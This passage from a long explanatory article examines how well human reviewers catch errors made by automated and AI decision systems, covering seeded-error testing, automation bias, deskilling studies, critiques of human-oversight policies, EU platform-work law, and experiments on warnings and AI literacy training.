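Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 for a 95% interval gives a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. A colleague who caught 35 of 50 might be just as good. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors, or 200.

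Buser and colleagues studied the same problem using nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That is acceptable for a first impression, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, which fitted their data, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 projections per screener and reaching 0.9 about 390.

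A reviewer who handles 50 short files a day, 2% of them seeded, sees one seeded file a day and reaches 100 in about 20 working weeks. If half of the seeded files contain correct decisions, reaching 100 errors takes twice as long. A reviewer who spends an hour on each file and handles eight a day would need more than two years to reach 100 seeded files. Radiologists in the Boston study saw about eight seeded cases each. In slow, careful work, seeded errors can teach reviewers useful lessons and give the organisation a pooled catch rate, but there are too few to rank individuals fairly. Twenty similar reviewers with 50 errors each would yield a pooled rate accurate to about 2.5 percentage points.

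The score must also predict whether people catch real errors. At the European airport, auditors regularly tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across nearly 1,200 of these tests, screeners who did better on projected threats were also more likely to catch the real items. Earlier evidence was weaker. Buser and colleagues cite work by Mitroff and others that found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

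### Artificial errors and watched staff

Critics object that seeded errors are artificial, so people may learn to spot the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the item was in an impossible position (such as a bomb that passed through the heel of a shoe) or because no terrorist would have put it there. A screener who looks for such oddities can score well and still miss a real gun.

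The researchers conclude that the method still works, because two-thirds of the images passed as realistic, and that airports can fix much of the problem. Screeners found fault with 65% of the images in which the item lay among loose belongings in a tray, but with only 8% of those in which it was inside a bag. An agency can make a comparable fix by using genuine past errors instead of invented ones, which often have a flaw that is too obvious, such as a birth date in the future.

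Even realistic seeded errors may differ from the errors the system makes now. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about software that AI systems write and test, proposes measuring this gap by dividing a checker's miss rate on the system's own flaws by the same checker's miss rate on independently seeded flaws. A reviewer who misses 40% of the machine's real errors and 20% of the seeded ones has a ratio of 2, so the seeded score makes the review look better than it is. Finding the ratio requires an independent re-examination of some ordinary files, which is expensive, but a small sample would reveal a large gap.

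Reviewers may also feel spied on, and they have some reason to, because some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Employers can tell staff that the programme exists without revealing which files are seeded, as airports do. The Boston radiologists gave written consent before their study began. The scores are also imprecise. A person who catches 80% of errors on average will sometimes catch only 35 in 50 by bad luck, which is a reason to use the scores for training before using them for discipline.

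Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said that projected threats made their work more engaging, and in which airports that used threat projection detected more threats than airports without it. Reviewers who spend all day agreeing with a machine might also welcome evidence that they are good at their job. The feedback should be accurate, however. Experimenters have reduced the prevalence effect with false feedback that exaggerated how much people missed, but an employer who tried this would lose the trust of its staff when they found out.

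The money might be better spent on a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Known cases let an organisation measure reviewers' performance, which a second reader alone does not, and they cost less than doubling the staff. But where two people already check each decision, the case for inserting known cases rests more on measurement and training than on any immediate rise in the catch rate.

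Practice on one set of errors may not prepare people for others. In a University of Illinois press release, McCarley's team suggested that initial training should last long enough to show screeners a variety of weapons, and that screeners may need further training as new weapons appear. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies found that screeners need both initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and keep a high detection rate, and international rules require both. An agency would likewise need new examples whenever its software changed.

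### Experience, practice and lost skill

Time on the job may not be enough to teach reviewers to catch errors, so even experienced staff may need practice on seeded errors. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) studied a system that compares the photograph on a passport application with a large database and lists similar faces. A person then decides whether any of them is a match. Student volunteers made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, did better by about 20 percentage points.

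The face-recognition software of 2015 is out of date, but the comparison between groups of people is still informative. Passport officers rarely learn that they have let an impostor through, so years of work may have taught them little. The examiners' advantage is consistent with a benefit from training and mentoring, though their employers may also have selected people who were already good with faces. Later work complicates the argument for feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment by Papesh and others in which people missed mismatches more often when they were rare, but only if they received feedback on their accuracy, apparently because the feedback taught them how rare mismatches were.

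Experience seems to protect people somewhat from bad advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

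| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at everyday accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one group, yet the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. The experiment probably exaggerated the problem, because its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient was at risk.

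Skill at the underlying task also helps little if people stop applying it when the machine is present. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the British health service. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. This suggests that reviewers should practise both with the machine's output and without it, because the two conditions call for different habits.

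People who rely on a machine may also lose skill. Sánchez describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who look inside the bowel with a camera. Their centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things may have changed over those months, such as the mix of patients, so the study cannot show that the AI caused the fall.

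A larger study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, differences small enough to be due to chance. The study does not rule out some loss, because the lower end of the statistical range corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

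The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI while their centres were using it routinely, but the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may relax on the days without it, and those who know it is no longer available may become careful again. Reviewers whose system occasionally goes down would be in a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors.

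The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% after they lost it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the last rate was no better than the first. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, which makes the comparison less certain. Still, the AI pointed out polyps to them for months without any clear lasting gain in their own ability to find them. An agency that wants to track and maintain its reviewers' skill could have them decide a sample of cases each month before they see the machine's recommendation.

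## The case that training is not enough

A trained reviewer may not have time to use the training. Someone who handles 50 short files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has nine minutes for each. If telephoning an employer takes 20 minutes, calling about half of the files would take 500 minutes, which is more than the 450 in the whole day. The reviewer could know which wage figures to distrust and still have to accept most of them unchecked.

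Among critics who think the problem lies in the job and the institution, some want employers to give reviewers more time, authority and protection. Others doubt that an agency should rely on reviewers at all until it has shown that they catch errors.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, made the more radical case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official be able to overrule the machine, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rest on the assumption that people can do this checking.

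Green's first premise is that people mostly cannot oversee automated decisions effectively. They follow wrong recommendations, and the ones they override are often right. The power to override therefore does not improve decisions by itself. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, the untrained reviewer with that power raised the number of mistakes from 500 to 725.

The next premise is that a promise of human review makes flawed systems look acceptable. If an agency's fraud software were wrong about nearly three flags in four, legislators would probably refuse to let the software issue penalties on its own. They might approve its use if the agency promised that an investigator would look at every flag, even though the software would be no better and nobody had measured how many wrong flags investigators stop.

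Finally, the promise of human review shifts blame onto the reviewer. When a bad decision is discovered, the vendor can reply that its software only gave advice, and the agency can reply that an employee signed off on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas this person takes the blame and protects the system. A training course could make the employee's position worse, since the certificate suggests that they should have known better.

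The premise about ability is too sweeping if it means nobody can do the job. Specialist facial examiners made far fewer errors than passport officers using the same software. The premise about acceptance is hard to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without the promise of review. Michigan's agency let its computer resolve most of its fraud findings alone, so the lack of a human check evidently did not deter it.

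Green's proposal holds despite both doubts, because it depends only on the weaker claim that reviewers' success should not be assumed. He wants to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. The options would include leaving the decision to people alone, leaving it to the algorithm alone, or combining the two.

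An agency could gather the evidence by testing reviewers on old cases whose right answers it knows. Some reviewers would decide the cases with the software and others without it, and the agency would compare both groups' results with those of the software alone. To pass, a reviewer would have to reduce the software's mistakes rather than add to them.

A requirement like this takes time and money, and while the agency runs its tests, people keep making the mistakes they made without the software. Reviewers may take more care in a trial than they will two years later with a backlog, and an agency that designs its own trial can choose easy cases. These are reasons to repeat the test in normal work and let outsiders check it, but they do not justify skipping it, since an agency that has never tested its reviewers knows even less about how well they perform.

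### Two experiments with professionals

Much of the research on automation bias used students or other volunteers, which leaves open whether people who make such decisions for a living do better. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The professionals made hiring or lending decisions and were given recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated.

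The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Those with the fair system made less gender-biased decisions, but some bias remained. Interviews afterwards showed that participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and that they needed guidance on when to override the system.

The overseers failed to tell good AI advice from bad, but they were not simply obeying the machine. According to an earlier summary by the Centre's policy unit, EU Policy Lab (2024), they "largely ignored AI advice". The unit's later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), emphasises that they followed good and bad advice equally often. Both can be true, because people who mostly rely on their own judgement will seldom follow either kind.

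Reviewers may have had little chance to notice discrimination. Preferring a man to a woman for one job can be reasonable, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone counts the recommendations over hundreds of applicants. The employer can do this, but a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot, however well trained. This is a good argument for giving the institution part of the task of detecting discrimination.

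The second experiment used errors that anyone could find in a single file. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, with a checklist marking each of its five parts as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested grade was too harsh. Others saw only one correct part, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested grade was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

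The researchers measured how far that grade was from the fair one. Accepting the suggestion unchanged would leave a gap of 3 points.

| Suggested grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

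When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error was 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, believing it came from an AI made no detectable difference.

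The errors that remained under both labels are at least as worrying. Even with a checklist that gave them the answer, the teachers' grades were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Some of this gap may have been deliberate, since several teachers told the researchers that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a hard home life when grading. The researchers' benchmark did not account for these factors.

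The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49 points) and little or none among the rest. The effect was also clear among teachers under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the comparison is tentative. It still gives some reason to doubt that a general introduction to AI would make people more sceptical, although being at ease with technology is different from knowing how a particular grading system fails.

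The Greek study was a survey in which each teacher graded one exercise, earned a €0.50 donation to charity and affected no real student. Real marking is harder in some ways because teachers work under time pressure and without a checklist. Neither experiment tested training. The Joint Research Centre varied the advice and the Greek study varied the label and the error, so the results show that professionals miss errors but not whether a course would have helped them. Goulas and colleagues recommend training in error patterns and bias detection on general grounds. One of them said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". One of their planned studies will examine whether simple, cheap interventions can change how teachers use AI tools.

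### What reviewers need besides training

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists a dozen mistaken beliefs behind weak oversight, including that reviewers have the authority to decide, have a proper way to override the system, and know what to do. The paper's recommendations include training, but also enough time for each review and stable, fair working conditions. The recommendations apply to systems that follow fixed rules as well as to AI, so they would cover software like Michigan's.

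Time is the condition that employers can most easily take away. In comments to the *Financial Times*, quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gave Gmail's account bans as an example and said that the people overseeing such decisions "are on a tight schedule" because they have so many cases. If a manager sets a quota by dividing the backlog by the number of staff, it will not reflect how long a proper check takes. It is better to time some thorough reviews and base the quota on those. However, more time does not guarantee better work. In the baggage-screening experiments, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

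Reviewers need the authority to question whatever caused an error. In Michigan, an investigator who could clear one claimant but not question the wage-averaging rule would have had to correct the same error in every file. Reviewers will also override less often than they should if agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a form, a supervisor's signature and a second interview, even if the policy lets them override freely.

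Reviewers also need evidence that did not come from the software. In the bank example, the payslips exposed the misleading income figure. If the reviewer's screen had shown only the software's income figure, the ratio and the confidence score, even the best-trained reviewer could only have checked that the ratio was calculated correctly. Some evidence is not in the file, such as what Michigan's agency learned when it reached claimants during its re-examination.

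The point at which reviewers see the software's recommendation matters too. The Greek teachers saw the suggested grade before they gave their own, and Goulas and colleagues found that they stayed close to it. Green discusses the alternative of having people decide before they see the recommendation. The reviewer reads the file, records a decision, compares it with the recommendation and looks at the case again only if the two differ, perhaps with a colleague. Deciding first takes about as long as working without the software, so an agency that bought it to save labour will probably reserve this procedure for its most serious decisions.

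The last condition is that overriding should not be riskier for the reviewer than agreeing. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong about a claimant. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding is the better choice. But if a mistaken override leads to a reprimand, while a mistaken agreement goes unnoticed or is blamed on the software, agreeing is safer for the reviewer. Training might make the reviewer 80% sure, but it would not remove the risk of a reprimand, so the reviewer might still agree.

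### A legal protection for overriding

Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions on workers. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. The article also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. The AI Act covers many more kinds of employer, but its article on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, contains no such protection.

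The directive matters to workers because an automated decision can cost them their income overnight. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), it bans firing by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate people. The European Commission said in a statement covered by The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* that workers also gain access to human review of significant decisions. But that review does little to help a courier trying to get an account back if the reviewer fears for their own job.

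Most member states have not yet fully written the protection into national law. They had until December 2, 2026 to do so for the whole directive, but only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, but in late November Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

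A directive binds governments, so a reviewer at a private company generally cannot rely on it in court until their country has passed its own law. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, but that takes years. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing the whistle-blower directive.

Even in the four countries that met the deadline, the clause may be hard to use. An employer that dismisses someone for overriding the software will seldom give that as the reason. It is more likely to cite slow work, and a reviewer who investigates files properly will often be slower than one who always agrees with the software. The protection would be stronger if employers also had to set quotas that leave time for an override.

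### Giving each case to a person or a machine

If people are bad at combining their own judgement with a machine's, an organisation could instead send each case to one or the other. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) explored this option with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Alongside the X-rays, the researchers showed them an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They took the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

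The AI was a 2019 model that used only the image, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average difference between their estimates and the AI's fell by about 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%. This fits the argument for independent evidence, because the history contained information that the AI did not have.

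The averages concealed gains and losses. The AI's estimates helped when they were close to zero, meaning that disease was very unlikely, and did harm when they were in the uncertain middle. Someone who used the estimates perfectly would never do worse on average for having them, so the radiologists must have been using them wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how with an equation in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

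log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

In the model, b is the weight radiologists gave the AI's evidence and d is the weight they gave their own reading. An ideal reasoner would set both to 1 and count only the AI evidence that added to their own reading. The best-fitting version of the model put b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

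The second mistake can push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. If 30% is a low score for an image with such a shadow, the radiologist's estimate should fall. But a radiologist who treats the score as fresh evidence will compare it with the 10% base rate and take it as a sign of disease. The AI's odds of 3 to 7 are 3.86 times the base odds of 1 to 9. Raising 3.86 to the power of 0.26 gives 1.42, so the radiologist's odds rise from 1 to 1.42 and the estimate rises to about 59% (leaving out the model's constant term).

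Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's score, about $10 for a radiologist's time and the cost of missing a disease. For one common finding, cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in about half of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. This division of labour would be faster and more accurate than having radiologists read every case, with or without AI. It would also give them regular practice without AI, which may help them keep their skills.

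Leaving some cases to the machine alone is risky because nobody checks them. The bank's software was 91% confident that it should decline the applicant who had been on parental leave, so under a rule that left confident cases to the machine, it would have turned her down without review. A bank or agency that assigned cases this way would have to re-examine a random sample of the machine's decisions. In sensitive areas, leaving any high-risk cases to the machine would also go against the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

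The calculation also assumes that the radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If they had combined the AI's estimates correctly with their own readings, it would have assigned many more cases to a radiologist with AI. A perfect combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues call for research on which training or experience could help people combine the two correctly. Their findings concern a system that outputs a probability for a specific disease, and it is an open question whether they apply to generative AI, which can write a whole report.

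### When conditions are good and reviewers still miss errors

Supporters of training reply that good working conditions don't help a reviewer who cannot recognise an error. Extra time and a telephone would not have helped a Michigan investigator who mistook the averaged wages for real ones.

The experiments that critics of training cite strengthen this reply. The Greek teachers could enter any grade, faced no penalty for disagreeing and had the marked answers in front of them. The radiologists had no time limit, and those offered a bonus for accuracy did no better than the others. Both groups had much of what the critics demand for reviewers, yet both did poorly with the machine's advice. These results fit Green's doubts about human ability, but they give little support to the idea that better conditions would be enough.

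The radiology study does not show that training works either. Before they started, the radiologists watched a video about the AI, read how it had performed in earlier research, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. Every participant had this training, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. It did not teach them to combine the AI's estimates with their own, and it fell well short of training that exposes reviewers to the AI's failures.

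Working conditions and skill multiply each other's effects. Suppose reviewers have time to examine 60% of the machine's errors properly, recognise half of those they examine, and have the authority to correct 90% of those they recognise. They would correct 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 27%, of the errors. Enough time for every file would raise that to 45%. Training that lifted recognition from 50% to 80%, with no extra time, would raise it to 43%. Both together would raise it to 72%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Reviewers who could not recognise errors would correct none, however small their caseload.

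An agency can find out whether its reviewers lack training or time by planting errors in their files and testing them twice, once during normal work and once, with different files, with no time limit. If they catch 30% of the errors in normal work and 35% with no time limit, a smaller caseload will achieve little, and they need to learn what the errors look like. If they catch 80% with no time limit, they already know, and the agency should hire more staff.

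## What experiments show about training and missed errors

To find out whether a course works, an agency has to compare reviewers who took it with similar reviewers who did not. It should count false overrides as well as missed errors, and test both groups again some months later to see whether the effect has faded. Most published experiments do only part of this. Many have no untrained group, few report both kinds of mistake, and the participants are often students. The experiments are most informative about whether being told that a machine makes errors protects people as effectively as encountering those errors.

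### Hearing about errors and running into them

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this with a simulation in which students look after the air supply of a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other readings within limits. When one breaks down, an automated aid raises an alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. Students can check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which then show their readings for ten seconds. Students also have two small side tasks, so checking the aid takes attention away from them.

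For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the procedure. Everyone first learned to find and repair faults without help. The researchers then introduced a diagnostic aid, warned everyone that it might fail, and told them to check it. The aid caught all ten practice faults for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew.

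In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard that the aid might fail, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. The students who had experienced silent failures had also checked more often while everything seemed fine, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

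Three faults later the aid stayed silent again, and 22.2% of the students without failure training missed the fault, compared with 18.2% of the others. The gap had almost vanished, probably because the first group had learned from the first silent fault what the others had learned in training. This supports the case for practice. Reviewers would be less likely to learn the same lesson at work because they seldom hear of their mistakes, whereas in the simulation an unnoticed fault soon pushes the readings far out of range.

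The groups were so small (18.2% is 2 people out of 11) that the exact percentages mean little. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested 88 students on a different failure, in which the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong fault. During training the aid was always right. Half of the students then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. After that, everyone received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had met the early error, 2 (4.5%) followed this last diagnosis, compared with 9 (20.4%) of the 44 who had not.

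Reichenbach and colleagues also tracked how much the students trusted the aid. A single early error lowered trust sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. But the students who had met the error kept checking even after their trust returned. Over two hours, they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among the others, and took no longer. This is encouraging for an agency that seeds errors, because it suggests that reviewers can regain confidence in a good system without going back to accepting whatever it recommends.

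In both experiments, the students without exposure had received a warning, so the results show what exposure adds to a warning. They don't measure the effect of the warning alone.

### What exposure leaves untouched

Students who had practised on silent failures were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test by Bahner and colleagues, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with about equal numbers from each group. Both groups had also been equally lax about verifying diagnoses, checking about 60% of the relevant readings.

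Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory that found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked no harder for faults when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and keep trusting the others. This is sensible in a way, since a faulty alarm does not prove that a diagnosis is wrong, and Bahner and colleagues call the effect desirable. But it means that training has to include every important way the system fails.

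If a benefits agency seeded only false flags, for example, its reviewers would probably examine flags more closely but trust the claims the software had cleared as much as before.

Exposure may also fail to help people who look at the right evidence without taking it in. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the last wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the readings, but the other five had opened every reading they needed. When questioned immediately afterwards, four of these five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, though the display had shown it far too low. Only one student knew the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

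Organisations can use a log to check that a reviewer opened the payslips before agreeing with the software, but not that the reviewer noticed what was in them. To test that, they can seed errors in the cases and see whether reviewers catch them.

Dietrich Manzey, who worked on both experiments, also wrote the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* with Raja Parasuraman. The review concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with this, since some students still made the error they had met before, and most made one they hadn't. The review also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This fits the results too, because experiencing a failure helped the students, and the others had just as much practice with an aid that worked. The method is still worth using, since it reduced one kind of error by about three-quarters,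 from 20.4% to 4.5%.

### Warnings

Warnings take much less effort than failure training. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants played doctors who classified 60 pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each picture. It was wrong on 10 of them, always those with one particular mix of colours. The task was easy enough for people to do well without the AI.

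In the first experiment, 175 students were split into three groups. When the AI gave bad advice about a picture, students who had been told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told that 80% were correct and 29% for those told neither. The two messages contain the same information, but only the one about errors reliably improved results compared with no message, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted work. By then, the students without a message were following the AI more often, while those told its error rate had stayed cautious.

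In the second experiment, some of the 198 participants read a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They made errors on about 17% of the critical pictures, compared with 30% for those who did not read it.

The third experiment repeated this warning with 243 people, using the same wording and task, and added a group who worked without AI. The warning had seemed to cut errors by almost half in the previous experiment, but this time it made no detectable difference while the AI was on. Error rates on the critical pictures were 32% with the warning and 35% without it. People who worked without AI made errors on only 4%.

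Vicente and Matute put more weight on what happened after they switched the AI off. People who had worked with it kept making its mistakes, but the warned group made fewer (15%, compared with 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never had the AI). The unwarned group still differed reliably from the people who had always worked alone, and the warned group no longer did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, which weakens the evidence that the warning protected anyone.

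The warnings did little harm, since warned and unwarned people made similar numbers of mistakes where the AI was right. More than 80% of those who used the AI in the third experiment said that they had spotted errors, and on average these people put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 16.7%. Even so, following the AI led them to make errors that they would hardly ever have made alone.

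Telling people to doubt everything did no better in a study by Peters and Scharlau (2025). According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, participants received AI advice on classifying shapes and on telling real images from AI-generated ones, and the advice got worse as the experiment went on. Some participants were explicitly told to question every piece of advice. This had hardly any effect on how they used the advice, and their performance tended to get worse. People did notice the growing number of errors and trusted the AI less as a result, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. As in Berlin, seeing the machine fail changed people's attitude far more than a warning did.

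### Short lessons in AI literacy

A lesson can go further than a warning by explaining why the machine can be wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether this explanation helps. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how the model works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The longer text took about four minutes to read. The pupils then worked on eight mathematical puzzles, each shown with a real answer from ChatGPT, and four of these answers were wrong.

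Pupils who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the other group. With so few pupils, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. But the lesson also made them reject 36.8% of the correct answers, against 19.1%, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Like the reviewer in the earlier table who had been given a warning, they became more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d'), which measures that ability, was about 0.7 without the lesson and 0.4 with it, calculated from the group averages.

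Those percentages look balanced only because half of the answers were wrong. If the same changes occurred among 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, reviewers would reject about 36 more wrong decisions and about 1,700 more correct ones.

Pupils who rejected a wrong answer to a puzzle usually did not find the right one. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong answers and replaced only 22 of them (32%) with the right one, when guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%. A benefits reviewer who senses that a fraud finding is wrong has an easier task, because clearing the claimant may be enough. A reviewer who must supply the right diagnosis or benefit amount needs to know the subject as well as the machine's weaknesses.

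Other brief texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short caution about a model's weakness on unfamiliar data made people rely less on its wrong advice. They also cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute AI literacy text made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. Chiang and Yin's text described a specific weakness, which may be one reason it worked, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. A study of 36 pupils is also too small to overturn the earlier results.

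A longer lesson with practical exercises had a more promising result. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. In small groups, the pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the question. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem. Without the pupils' knowledge, half of the suggestions left out essential information.

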